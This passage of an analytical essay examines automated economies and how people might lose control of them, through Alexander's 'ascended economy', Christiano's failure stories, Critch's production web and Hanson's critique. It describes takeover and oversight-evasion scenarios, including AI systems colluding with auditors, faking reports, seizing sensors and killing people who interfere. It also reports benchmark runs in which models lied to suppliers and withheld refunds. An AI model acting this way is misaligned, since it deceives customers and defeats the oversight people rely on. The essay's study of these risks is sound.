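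In the steel and robot loop, the 20% gain is spread over two steps, building a robot and mining with it, so $\alpha = \sqrt{1.2}$, or about 1.095. The matching price of a robot is 10.95 tonnes of steel, which the firms can work out without a human customer. The robot firm spends 10 tonnes and receives 10.95, and the steel firm pays 10.95 and mines 12, so each makes about 9.5%.

A real loop would need far more goods, and a single missing one can stop it. Suppose each robot also needs a chip, which the two firms must get from outside in exchange for 2 tonnes of steel. Each robot then takes 12 tonnes of steel in all, and growth stops, as it did when people bought the steel for saucepans. Alexander says he doesn't understand the economy nearly well enough to judge whether a whole set of industries could form a closed loop, but that one such loop would be enough.

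### Who would pay for it?

The two firms' accounts don't show why anyone would supply the 1,000 tonnes of steel needed to start. An investor who did would own 1,200 tonnes a generation later, but she can't consume steel. If she sells some to a builder, the loop is no longer closed. If nobody outside the loop will ever want steel or robots, her growing holding is useless to her. She might still invest in the hope of selling to another investor, but that is a bubble, and it ends when new investors stop coming. Tugan-Baranovsky avoided the problem by assuming that capitalists reinvest whatever they don't consume, and von Neumann assumed something similar.

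Alexander sees the difficulty and makes a historical argument against his own scenario. An economy starts with people and no companies, so the first companies have to sell to people. Later companies can sell to those companies, and so on. However long the chain becomes, each later company exists to supply something an earlier one needs, and the first companies exist to serve human customers. Nobody in the chain wants a pointless loop, so nobody pays to build one. A rich person could fund one herself, but Alexander can't think why she would want to.

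He makes the same argument about ownership. People had to invest in the first company. If it buys shares in a second, and the second in a third, the profits still go back to the original investors, and people remain what he calls the stockholders of last resort. He is unsure of this and adds "is this right?" in brackets.

A reader named Graeme also objected in the comments that he could see how to replace managers and investors, but not the seven billion consumers. Even if AI made nearly all of them economically useless within a few years, he argued, the owners of the first AI systems would remain, a few million extremely rich people. The economy could also move only as fast as people put AI in charge of things, which would give them time to choose something else.

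The argument from origins is sound about why people found companies, but companies can outlive the reason for their founding. For example, a steel firm might sell 2 of every 12 tonnes to a carmaker, which keeps the steel firm's stock of robots level. If the carmaker's customers then lose their wages, the carmaker closes. If the steel firm follows a fixed rule to trade any unsold steel for robots, its stock of robots begins to grow by 20% a generation. Nobody designed this loop or paid for it, because the mines and robots were already there.

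Human owners, however, would soon notice that their dividends, which used to come from the carmaker's money, had stopped while the firm accumulated robots. They would tell the managers to find other buyers or sell the firm. So the loop lasts only if the owners can't give that order or if no owners are left. The argument about customers therefore depends on the argument about shareholders, which Alexander was less sure of.

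### Accidents, layers and machines with wishes

Alexander allows some exceptions, the simplest being that a loop might form by accident. His example is a textbook about flies. *The $23 Million Book* (2011) quotes the biologist Michael Eisen's account of a researcher in his laboratory who went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic from 1992. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. The price of a new copy later reached $23,698,655.93. Eisen's brother, in *Compilation of links about my brother Michael's story on Amazon's $23million book* (2011), attributes this to a feedback loop between automated pricing systems.

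Such a loop needs only two simple rules. Suppose one seller's program always sets its price 1% below its rival's, while the rival's program always sets its price 25% above the first seller's. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or 1.2375, so a book that starts at $50 passes $23 million after about sixty rounds. Each rule makes some sense alone, since one seller wants to be the cheapest and the other may count on its reputation to sell at a higher price, but neither program checks whether a person would pay the result.

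This is a good example of two programs doing something neither seller intended, but a much weaker example of a self-sustaining economy. The programs only changed a price on a web page, which took almost no resources, and they could have kept raising it without selling a book. A steel firm that made the same kind of mistake would need ore and energy for every round. The loop also didn't shut readers out, because they could still buy used copies.

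Another exception is slower. Suppose that a hundred layers of companies lie between a mine and the people it ultimately serves, and that each layer's aims are slightly "skew", in Alexander's word, to those of the layer before. If each matches its customer's aims by 99%, the match between the mine and the people is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

This multiplication works when the errors are independent. Suppose each company's aim is an arrow, and the match between two aims is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A match of 0.99 then means the arrows point about 8 degrees apart. If each arrow strays in a random direction, the average match after a hundred layers is 0.37. If they all stray in the same direction, the eleventh arrow is already almost at right angles to what people want.

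Alexander's real-world example is a proposal to spend millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London. Light takes about 19 milliseconds to travel between the two cities, so a computer on a platform can receive data from both markets before a trader in either city can receive it from the other. Alexander isn't sure which human need this serves, and he doesn't know how much of an economy could consist of such projects.

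Final customers put some limit on how far small errors add up. A chain whose layers match by 99.5% ends up at 0.61, so for the same effort it delivers about two-thirds more of what people want than the chain at 0.37. If people are still paying, the better chain can charge less and take the business. Errors can therefore add up where customers can't tell the difference or have too little money to matter, but in an ordinary car market the worst of them should show up as cars that cost too much. This check fails in Ely and Szentes's model because buyers can't see the fault in the machines.

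In the last exception, a philanthropist might deliberately set up an automated charity to support mathematics permanently. In Alexander's figures, 99.9% of the preferences guiding the economy would then be human and 0.1% would be a program's. He finds this fairly harmless because the charity's influence is limited to its share of the money.

But that share need not stay at 0.1%. If all wealth earns 5% a year, people spend enough that their own wealth grows by only 2%, and the charity spends nothing, the charity would own half of all wealth after about 240 years. A charity that really supported mathematics would have to spend, and its money would go to mathematicians, who buy food. The danger comes from an entity whose only goal is a larger endowment. Governments have ways to limit such growth, and US law already requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year,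 which would stop it in this example.

Without any of these exceptions, Alexander expects production to far outgrow the population it serves. He imagines an economy that spreads across the galaxy at nearly the speed of light while still serving the same few billion customers. Rich people already buy water from particular glaciers because they can't think of anything better to spend the money on, and in his scenario they buy it from glaciers on Pluto. He thinks such an economy sounds rather good, especially if governments or charities gave every citizen a few shares.

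### From regulation to alignment

Alexander's main worry is that nobody could control such companies. He argues that companies already pollute, lobby their regulators and sue their critics because making money is a simple goal, while making money without harming anyone is complicated and hard to measure. Governments add rules, and companies look for ways around them. A company without people would have only the scruples that somebody had programmed into it, and it would be better at finding loopholes. Alexander concludes that the political problem of regulating companies would become the scientific problem of "Friendly AI", an older name for what researchers now call alignment. He considers this very bad news because he thinks that problem is extremely hard.

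Alexander gives the example of an ascended company that would pave the Amazon rainforest for profit, as human companies do. Brazil could ban this, and programmers could tell the company to obey local law, but the company would then treat the law as a list of obstacles to its goal, and a sufficiently clever system would find a way around any such list. An instruction to maximize shareholder value might not protect the shareholders either, since it doesn't require them to be alive. Or the company might break into the stock exchange's computers, set its own share price to infinity and do nothing further. Researchers call this wireheading, where a system tampers with the measure of its success instead of doing its task.

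Alexander also thinks governments would have trouble regulating such companies. He imagines a ride-hailing service that exists only as software, takes payment in Bitcoin and gives a small share to anyone who runs it on their computer. The police could arrest the programmer, but to stop the service they would have to arrest every driver and passenger. That may well be true of an app, but a steel mill stands in one place and needs a power line, so a government could cut off its electricity even if it couldn't control its software. The firms at the centre of Alexander's steel and robot loop would be the easiest to regulate in this way, at least while people control the power stations and the police.

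Alexander did not expect the scenario to happen. He called it "nowhere near weird enough to be the real future" and thought a superintelligent AI would probably emerge in a laboratory and change everything before anyone could build an economy around it. But if growth was fast and there was no sudden leap in intelligence, as Hanson assumed, and ordinary AI did the work instead of ems, he thought the result would be roughly the ascended economy. He thought the first couple of years probably wouldn't be so bad, and that people would see the danger coming, which might encourage alignment research. He also hoped the companies might agree on laws among themselves to protect economic growth, perhaps including one against killing all humans.

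### Murphy on who owns the ore

Hanson's reply to the review, on Overcoming Bias, discussed the value of ems' lives but not the closed loop. The economist Robert Murphy addressed the loop in *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), an article for the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a US free-market organization.

Murphy first calls the loop physically impossible, because one robot and one unit of steel can't go on producing each other forever without loss. That is true of a sealed system, but a mine takes in ore and energy from outside. He also argues that both firms could survive only if steel and robots always had the same value, which would leave nobody in the business earning a return. That would be true if a robot mined exactly as much steel as it took to build. If it mines 12 tonnes and takes 10 to build, both firms make a profit. Murphy himself calls both points quibbles.

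Murphy's more serious argument is about prices. He follows Carl Menger, the founder of the Austrian school of economics, who held that a thing's value starts with its final customer. People enjoy wine, so they pay for bottles, so bottlers pay for grapes, and so land that can grow grapes is expensive. Murphy thinks that every firm, whoever or whatever runs it, ultimately depends on somebody's wishes because it has to make a profit to survive. Von Neumann's prices are a counterexample to the general claim, because two firms can trade profitably at 10.95 tonnes a robot when no person wants either product. But the firms also need things that people do want, such as land and energy, and have to offer the owners something in return.

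Murphy's best point is that Alexander never says who owns the ore. If people own it, the robots can't multiply without their permission. The arithmetic supports him. A landowner who charges 2 tonnes for every 12 mined stops the loop from growing, and one who charges more makes it shrink. Murphy suggests that if people are bothered by robots filling the solar system, somebody should be given property rights in its various parts. A reader named Tel replied that whoever gets there first and can defend the place usually ends up owning it, and that would be the robots or the company that sent them.

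A commenter called Transformer raised a harder problem under *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (Murphy, 2016), Murphy's announcement of the article. Murphy had written that machines would control only the resources they had earned by serving the original human owners. Transformer asked why very efficient machines couldn't earn enough to buy all the land and ore. People would then have gradually lost control of the economy, even though they had sold willingly and nobody had broken a law.

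Murphy answered with an analogy to American slavery in 1855. Enslaved people were legally property, so they couldn't have come to own an economy by accident while all legal titles stayed the same. Some owner would first have had to choose to free them. Similarly, somebody might one day program his robots to explore the solar system and stop taking orders from him, but Murphy didn't think humanity needed to worry about it. Transformer replied that the gradual version was still possible, in which one group grew faster and bought up the land while the other used up its capital and finally lived on charity.

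Murphy's analogy is a fair answer to the idea that machines could acquire property without anyone deciding to let them. It is less reassuring once somebody has decided to, because a hundred freed robots would number about 11,700 after fifty generations even if they paid 1 tonne in every 12 for their ore. The analogy also doesn't solve the problem of owners selling their mines. A landowner who collects that tonne has an income that grows by 10% a generation along with the loop, but one who sells the mine outright and spends the money leaves herself and her children with no further income from it.

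## Christiano's stories of firms that pursue measurable goals

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who once led OpenAI's language model alignment team, has described how people could lose control of an economy while still owning all of it. In his stories, AI systems run firms for human shareholders and customers, and the systems keep getting better at whatever people can measure. Those people gradually lose the ability to tell whether the firms are serving them.

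### From clean water to a green light

Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (March 2019) starts with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. There is no such test for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because the answer depends on what kind of society he wants and whether Alice would help create it. Machine learning improves software by trying many options and keeping those that score well, so it helps the persuader far more than the adviser. Christiano sees the same gap between fewer reported crimes and less crime, and between wealth on paper and real control over resources.

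Profit is the obvious measure for a firm. Christiano expects it to be a reasonable guide at first to the value that firms deliver, but thinks firms will eventually earn it mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. He doesn't trace this change in a particular firm, so suppose that one makes water filters. At first, families buy them because the water tastes better and an independent laboratory has found that they remove lead. A rival with worse filters loses customers, so profit tracks value fairly well.

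The firm then lets software choose its designs and advertising by testing thousands of variations. A better cartridge adds $2 to the cost of a filter and $3 to its price. An indicator light that stays green whatever the cartridge's condition adds 10 cents to the cost and the same $3 to the price. Customers can't taste lead, so they are just as pleased with the light. If the software can make only one change, it picks the light, which adds $2.90 in profit per filter, compared with $1 for the cartridge.

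Next, the software passes the regulator's test with a design that filters well only under the test's conditions. People have done this without AI. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and run cleanly only during the test. Finally, the firm's investors receive real dividends, and one of them wants to spend hers on wells for poor villages. She hires an automated advisory service that learns from its clients' satisfaction ratings. Photographs of smiling children raise the ratings as much as working wells do, and they cost less. She still owns her shares, but they no longer give her any influence over what she cares about.

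More trial and error does not by itself make profit a bad guide. Write the extra profit from a change as $P = V + M$, where $V$ comes from serving customers better and $M$ from misleading them. If the two vary independently around zero, on bell curves of the same width, then

$$E[V \mid P] = \tfrac{1}{2}P$$

On average, half of the profit from the winning change comes from a real improvement, whether the software tried ten changes or a million. Customers would keep gaining, though less than one would infer from the accounts. They end up worse off only if misleading them also harms them, as when the green light hides lead, and the harm grows larger than the benefit of the improvements.

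History gives some support to the optimistic case. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020) mention researcher Ben Garfinkel's point that people have relied on more and more proxies since the industrial revolution, and pursued them harder, while life has kept getting better. Christiano's essay answers that people notice when a proxy fails and replace it with a better one, as regulators did by testing cars on the road. He expects this to keep working for a while, until the economy becomes too complicated for people to correct the proxies themselves. They would then have to leave the corrections to trial and error as well, which needs a measurable goal of its own.

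The second half of the essay describes a different danger. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well only because good behaviour gets them deployed. Such systems might stop cooperating during a war or natural disaster, when people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation. The filter firm's troubles can arise without this, because its software has no hidden aim and raises profit as its makers trained it to. The two dangers are related, however. A firm that only misleads its customers can still lose a lawsuit, but Christiano has since written that he thinks power-seeking by AI systems is the main way the damage would become permanent.

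### Good news from the factory

Christiano worked the idea out in more detail in "Another (outer) alignment failure story" (2021). "Outer" means that the fault lies in the goal people set, not in how well the machines learned it. He posted the story soon after Andrew Critch posted a similar one, and the two then debated whether better-aligned machines or better coordination among people would do more to prevent such an outcome.

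In this story, AI systems run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. They also design the robots, audit companies and decide which get investment. People make a lot of money and at first understand roughly what is happening. Once the designs become too complicated for them to check, they judge by results. Shareholders get paid, the products are popular, and the numbers in people's accounts go up.

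The early failures are crude. An automated financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which looks like an excellent investment until he tries to withdraw the money. A factory colludes with its automated auditors to report strong fourth-quarter results that aren't backed by any revenue. People respond sensibly by penalizing the systems whenever a fraud is later discovered, so that the systems learn to avoid any plan that somebody will eventually recognize as fraud. They also audit the auditors and install more cameras.

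These reforms work for a long time, and they explain why the reports stay good after people have lost control. Training against a measure removes the failures that the measure can detect. If auditors can eventually detect 95 of 100 kinds of failure, enough training leaves only the other five, and the reports show no failures.

Meanwhile, the factories now make mostly components for other automated factories, which is grade (b), production mostly for other firms. Human chief executives still choose which work to delegate, but AI assistants give them their talking points. Inspectors who take a factory apart find large numbers of robots whose purpose they can't work out, and they can't tell whether the factory makes household goods or weapons without asking another AI system. People also train AI watchdogs to warn them of danger, but a system trained to find frightening stories will always find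 some, and eventually nobody can tell which are real.

Many people in the story are scared, and for a while they could still shut everything down. But a country that did so alone would fall behind its rivals militarily. Life is also pleasant, with beautiful new houses and excellent products, so it is hard to say what the harm is. In the end, the machines seize the sensors and data centres and stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere. They replace the data used in training with images of perfect news, which fully satisfy the only standard the machines ever had.

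Christiano did not think this was the most likely future. He wrote that, compared with what he expects, the story assumes harder alignment and a more competent society, and turns out worse. The violent ending is the least certain part. It requires machines that are disposed to forge evidence rather than produce good results, and that can do so all at once after years of being penalized for even small frauds. The long period before the ending, when people can't interpret what they own, depends on much weaker assumptions.

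Governments pass regulations and sign treaties during that period, and people don't really understand how these work, but the shareholders never lose ownership of the firms in the story. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano compared humanity's position to that of a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever happens, and doesn't know whom to talk to or hold accountable. He said people couldn't simply take the work back because they would have nobody comparably efficient to give it to, and because a workforce of, say, a hundred billion AI systems could prevent ten billion people from trying.

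People also remain customers in both stories, but their purchases and ratings gradually stop indicating whether products benefit them. If a family buys a water filter whose green light falsely signals that the water is clean, the sale still counts as final demand in economic statistics. Competition makes this worse, because a firm that spends money on benefits its customers can't detect has higher costs than one that doesn't. *Gradual Disempowerment* later applied similar reasoning to the economy as a whole.

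### Hanson and the twelve-year-old monarch

Robin Hanson replied within weeks of the 2019 essay. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he argued that Christiano was describing a problem economists have studied for decades. In this problem, a principal, such as a firm's owner, pays an agent, such as a manager, whom she can't fully observe. Suppose the manager would take the job for $100,000, but the owner pays $130,000 so that he has something to lose if she catches him being lazy. The extra $30,000 is an agency rent. The owner may also get less work than she wanted, which is an agency failure.

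Hanson thought these losses grow roughly in line with the activity. A better agent who doubles an owner's gains may also double what she loses to him, but she still comes out ahead. To Hanson, Christiano's story seemed to require losses that grow so much faster than gains that people end up ruined. He knew of no support for this in the literature, whose models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict only modest rents. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would do worse with cleverer ones. He concluded that anyone who thinks AI is different has to show why.

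Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, took up the example in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. He cited Edward V of England, whose protector Richard III deposed him and probably had him killed, and Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, who lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists study agents in places where courts and rivals punish serious betrayal. A reader objected that advisers overthrow adult rulers too, so only a higher rate among children would show that the gap in ability matters. Armstrong replied that he had chosen child rulers mainly because Hanson had used one as his example. The objection does not undermine his point about institutions, which concerns what agents can get away with, whatever the ruler's age.

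When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether he expected enormous agency rents, he said he didn't. He expected AI systems to earn ordinary rents and thought people would probably become richer in absolute terms, just as a richer China makes Americans better off unless the two countries come into conflict. He worried that the rents would add up until AI systems had more influence over the future than people did. This reply answers Hanson by weakening the claim, and Carlier and Davidson concede that Hanson had read the original essay reasonably. It also raises the question of what software that can't legally own anything would do with a rent. Carlier and Davidson suggest that the rent might take the form of extra computing power, and point out that a system switched off after each task can't save.

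They also looked for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent and, after consulting several contract theorists, found only two papers. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that economists give little attention to principals who overlook a harmful option because the results are too obvious. If a model assumes that an owner rewards a result and doesn't know her agent can achieve it in a disastrous way, the disaster follows directly from the assumptions, and there is nothing left to prove. In the comments, Hanson said that people can make the same complaints about limited and brittle models against any theory. He also thought that if this kind of ignorance explained many real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to model it.

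Hanson's case works well against the claim that cleverer AI makes customers poorer. It is less convincing against the 2021 story, partly because the factories in that story meet all the conditions that, in his own summary of the research, make agents harder to manage. These include actions hidden from the principal and from other agents, unreliable information about results, and agents who can easily coordinate. In a standard model, the principal sees at least a noisy signal of the result and can base the agent's pay on it, but in Christiano's story the agents build and maintain the instruments that produce the signal.

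*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses the same economics to reach a less comforting conclusion. It argues that economists already have concepts for what AI researchers call scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own goals.

### Evidence from simulated shops

Researchers can test a small part of this by training AI systems to win customers and checking what else changes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried this with two small language models, Llama and Qwen. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for 1,024 electronics products from Amazon. Another AI model played twenty customers with different personalities, who commented on the two pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the sales models on the pitches that most customers preferred and, in one version, also on the customers' comments. They tested the trained models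 on 1,024 other products, using a separate model to check each pitch against the product's description.

After training on comments, Llama beat its untrained version in 55.9% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. Real people preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the improvement wasn't limited to the simulated customers. The share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The models became less truthful even though they were instructed to stick to the facts.

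The paper reports a 14% rise in misrepresentation, which amounts to about three extra pitches in a thousand. Even if each of those had turned a loss into a win, they would account for only about 0.3 of the 5.9 percentage points that Llama gained. Nearly all of the gain must have come from pitches that the checking model considered accurate. Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.27% with almost no gain in sales. In a separate test with social media posts, training on comments nearly tripled Qwen's rate of disinformation but reduced Llama's. So the study supports the direction of Christiano's argument in most cases, but the effect on sales pitches was small, and profit would still have been a fairly good proxy for these firms.

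Tests in which an AI system runs a whole business give it more ways to cheat. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year, dealing with difficult suppliers and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end of the year, so paying a deserved refund only lowers it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record in 2026 with an average final balance of $11,182. During the test, it invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

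Results from an earlier Anthropic model suggest that honesty may lower earnings in this test. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception seen in that model's predecessors, though some price-fixing remained. The model also earned less, but the models differ in many other ways, so honesty may not be the reason. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that deception had returned in the newer model. Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper competing offer that didn't exist, and it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate his prices.

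Andon Labs could quote that plan because Fable 5 had written it in plain English and the business was small enough for a person to check. The owners in Christiano's 2021 story would have to ask another AI system what a plan meant.

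## Critch's production web

In Andrew Critch's production web, the trouble starts because automated firms prefer to trade with one another, since they close deals faster than other firms. In time, they can supply one another with everything they need. In Christiano's stories, by contrast, people lose control of the firms because they can't measure what they really want. Critch posted his story on 31 March 2021, a week before Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, and the two argued in the comments about whether Critch's scenario could happen to firms that do what their owners want.

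### From management software to a closed loop

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines several technology companies selling a "management assistant", a program that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can also run their staff directly and settle quarrels between colleagues. Firms without it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes takes over the chief executive's job. One company develops a version that writes software, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots do nearly all the work in the leading firms, and the former employees have left with generous retirement packages.

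Firms then begin to choose different trading partners. Suppose an automated construction company needs steel for a new plant. One supplier's managers take three weeks to agree a contract, while an automated supplier answers within a minute, offers four alternatives and revises its price whenever the plans change. The construction company would probably choose the automated supplier even if its steel cost slightly more, because a three-week delay is expensive. The slower supplier loses the order even though nobody decided to exclude human managers, and it now has to automate or look for slower customers.

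After enough of these choices, automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities deal mostly with one another and with a new kind of "precision manufacturing" company, which can build almost anything given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale AI risks by Critch and the Berkeley AI researcher Stuart Russell, retells the story and adds freight companies. The materials firms supply the builders, the builders put up factories and power stations, and the precision manufacturers make machines for everyone. This is a closed production loop, and a more complete one than Alexander's steel and mining robots, provided the precision manufacturers can make everything the loop needs, including advanced chips.

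In the 2021 version, the firms find banks too slow and switch to purely digital currencies, so regulators lose the records they would need for an audit. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. The courts can't do much, because US antitrust law mainly covers harm to consumers, and consumers are getting excellent goods at very low prices. By the time people agree that the firms are a danger, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them, so the firms no longer need to appease anybody. They use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen, none of which machines need, and humanity dies out.

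People keep legal ownership throughout this story, and the shareholders and boards are still there when the loop closes. The economy starts in grade (a), with machines working for human owners and buyers, but ends up behaving like grade (c).

### What Critch and Russell changed

In the 2021 version, each firm was, loosely speaking, "maximizing production" in its industry. In the 2023 version, each firm pursues a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which its software has learned by imitating human business leaders. These aims are more believable, because shareholders don't ask for as much production as possible, but plenty of executives like running a big company. The management assistant now recommends decisions that also bring managers good publicity and useful contacts, so the software partly serves the managers from the beginning, possibly at the owners' expense.

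The ending is also less final. Farmland and water are disappearing at an alarming rate, and people have to decide when and how to physically shut the firms down. At best they succeed and face decades of economic disruption and perhaps famine. At worst they fight a war against the companies, or die before they can organize a defence.

Critch and Russell say that the turn from helpful to harmful is only one way the story could continue. That turn is the least developed part of the story. Both versions explain in detail why firms automate and trade with each other, but neither describes how any particular firm decides to stop serving people.

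### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch thinks such details matter less than the overall pattern, which he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter which people, firms or machines carry out its steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and she hurries to catch up, so the walk is robust. Different people may lead at different times without changing where the group ends up, so it is also agent-agnostic. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

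Critch tells several versions of the production web story to make this point. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. Firms then move to countries with looser rules, whose economies boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In each version, competitive pressure brings those who depart from the course back to it, as the friend's wish to rejoin the group does on the walk.

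The fastest version replaces firms with decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which keep their rules and funds in programs on a blockchain. The DAOs win people over with free houses, cars and yachts, then cover the Earth with factories that build factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day. If none shut down, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days, so limited materials would have to slow the process long before that. Readers pointed out the resemblance to Dick's "Autofac", which Critch hadn't read.

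Critch wrote all these versions himself, so their similar endings aren't evidence that real economies would end up the same way. One reader, who has everyone he mentors study the post, questioned its assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may object to firms without people. These frictions could just delay the outcome, but a delay would matter a lot if people used it to agree on rules.

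Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, explained it under the name tkgilbert as the claim that some outcomes depend more on the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies, unions or captured regulators, than on what a particular firm does. Critch accepts that one can also describe the same events firm by firm, much as biology and chemistry both describe the human body. He wants to give each firm better goals, the remedy suggested by looking at firms individually, and also to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them at once. He doesn't think every robust process is harmful, and he supports a proposal for companies to compete at finding better ways to regulate AI.

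### The flash crash and the oil companies

Critch and Russell use the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 to show that automated systems can do harm when nobody in particular is responsible. Stock-trading programs at many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage.

US regulators traced the start of the crash to one investor's automated order to sell about $4 billion of futures, but the sale would not have become a collapse without the other programs. Prices began to recover after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems halted trading in those futures for five seconds. This supports Critch's advice about remedies, because the pause applied to everyone, while a single cautious trading firm would only have left the market to the others. The crash is weaker evidence for the production web itself,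 because it was over within the hour, everyone could see that prices were wrong, and the exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades. A production web could do damage that can't be reversed, such as draining an aquifer.

The fossil fuel industry is a better comparison for the later part of the story. People built it, yet governments find it very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulation in many countries. Critch and Russell think an "AI industry" could do the same and move much faster. They also mention ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees.

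Oil companies, however, are hard to shut down in large part because they have human shareholders who want the dividends and human customers who want to drive. An industry that was killing its own shareholders and customers would have far fewer defenders, so it would have to rely on force or on people being unable to live without it. The comparison shows how people could hesitate for decades while they still benefit, but not that an industry could survive once nearly everyone wanted it gone.

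### Why would a firm abandon its shareholders?

Christiano's main objection was that if each firm's AI system really wants to benefit its shareholders, it will give them the proceeds or use the money as the shareholders ask. It will still automate, trade with other fast firms and invest heavily, just as Critch describes, because all of this makes money. But if food or oxygen runs short, it will work as hard to secure them as it does to secure electricity. Christiano asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders could disappear if every machine has it, and why an honest automated chief executive wouldn't simply warn the board.

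In Critch's answer, the automated chief executive starts out doing nearly what the board wants and meets with the board regularly to stay that way. The meetings slow the company down, and rival companies hold fewer of them, so the board tells the system to act without consulting it. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they can't reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law.

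A made-up example shows why no board would stop alone. Suppose two rival companies each earn their owners $10 million a year while both boards hold regular checks. If only one board drops them, its company earns $12 million and the other earns $6 million. If both do, each company earns $8 million, because unsupervised software wastes some money on things the owners don't want. Each board does better without checks whatever its rival does, since 12 is more than 10 and 8 is more than 6. So both drop them, and each company earns $2 million a year less than if both had kept them.

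These owners are worse off than they could have been, but $8 million is still a good income. Critch's ending requires the losses to keep growing until the owners receive nothing, and the boards to be unable to take back control even then. Christiano thought a system that would let this happen had been badly misaligned all along. In his view, software that keeps its owners content day to day while drifting away from what they want, or that behaves well only when somebody checks, is a standard example of the problem alignment research tries to solve.

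Critch and Christiano disagreed partly because they used the word "aligned" differently. Christiano tended to ask whether a system was aligned, while Critch asked how aligned it was and thought small shortfalls could build up over very many decisions. Another reader suggested that they might also disagree about how much work a check takes. If a small team can fix the system in two days, it has strayed only slightly from what its owners want, and the boards in Critch's story are skipping an easy precaution. If checking takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, it was never very close to what its owners wanted.

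### What a lower savings rate costs

Critch also argued that firms that aim only to acquire more resources tend to outcompete firms with other goals, such as a good life for people. Christiano replied that they would win only very slowly. He imagined an economy where the average saver reinvests 99% of her income and one person reinvests 95%. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he said, that person's share would have fallen by about half.

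He slightly overstated the loss. If everyone earns the same rate of return, wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved. While the economy grows by a factor of 10,000, the person's wealth grows by 10,000 to the power 0.95/0.99. Her share therefore changes by the factor

$$10{,}000^{\,0.95/0.99 \,-\, 1} \approx 0.69$$

She loses about 31% of her share, and it would halve only after the economy had grown about 28 million-fold. The correction strengthens Christiano's point, since she spends five times as large a fraction of her income as the average saver and still ends up almost 6,900 times richer. Apparently, people could live well and keep their influence.

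The result depends on people saving nearly everything, however. Christiano himself put today's worldwide savings rate at only about 25%. The same formula gives:

| Fraction of income saved | Share left after 10,000-fold growth | Growth in own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 6,900 times |
| 90% | 43% | 4,300 times |
| 50% | 1.0% | 105 times |
| 25% | 0.1% | 10 times |

Someone who kept saving a quarter of her income would be ten times richer but have a thousandth of her former share of total wealth. Whether that is a disaster depends on what she needs to buy. She lives very well if houses and medicine get cheaper, but if firms bid up the price of farmland as fast as the economy grows, she can afford only a thousandth as much land as before. The things that run out in Critch's story are like farmland, and some of them, such as the atmosphere, have no owner to charge for their use. Christiano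 considered the possibility of keeping the planet habitable becoming very expensive relative to the size of the economy, and found no version of it plausible. He also noted that taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than this difference in saving moves the other way.

Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run. He was worried about the early race, when a group that cares only about power might pull ahead before anyone organized against it. Savings rates are a poor guide to that race because the formula assumes equal returns. For example, suppose two groups of firms start at the same size. Those without human checks double every year, while those with checks grow by 50%. After five years, the share held by firms with checks has fallen from half of the total to about 19%. The difference between saving 95% and 99% has a much smaller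 effect.

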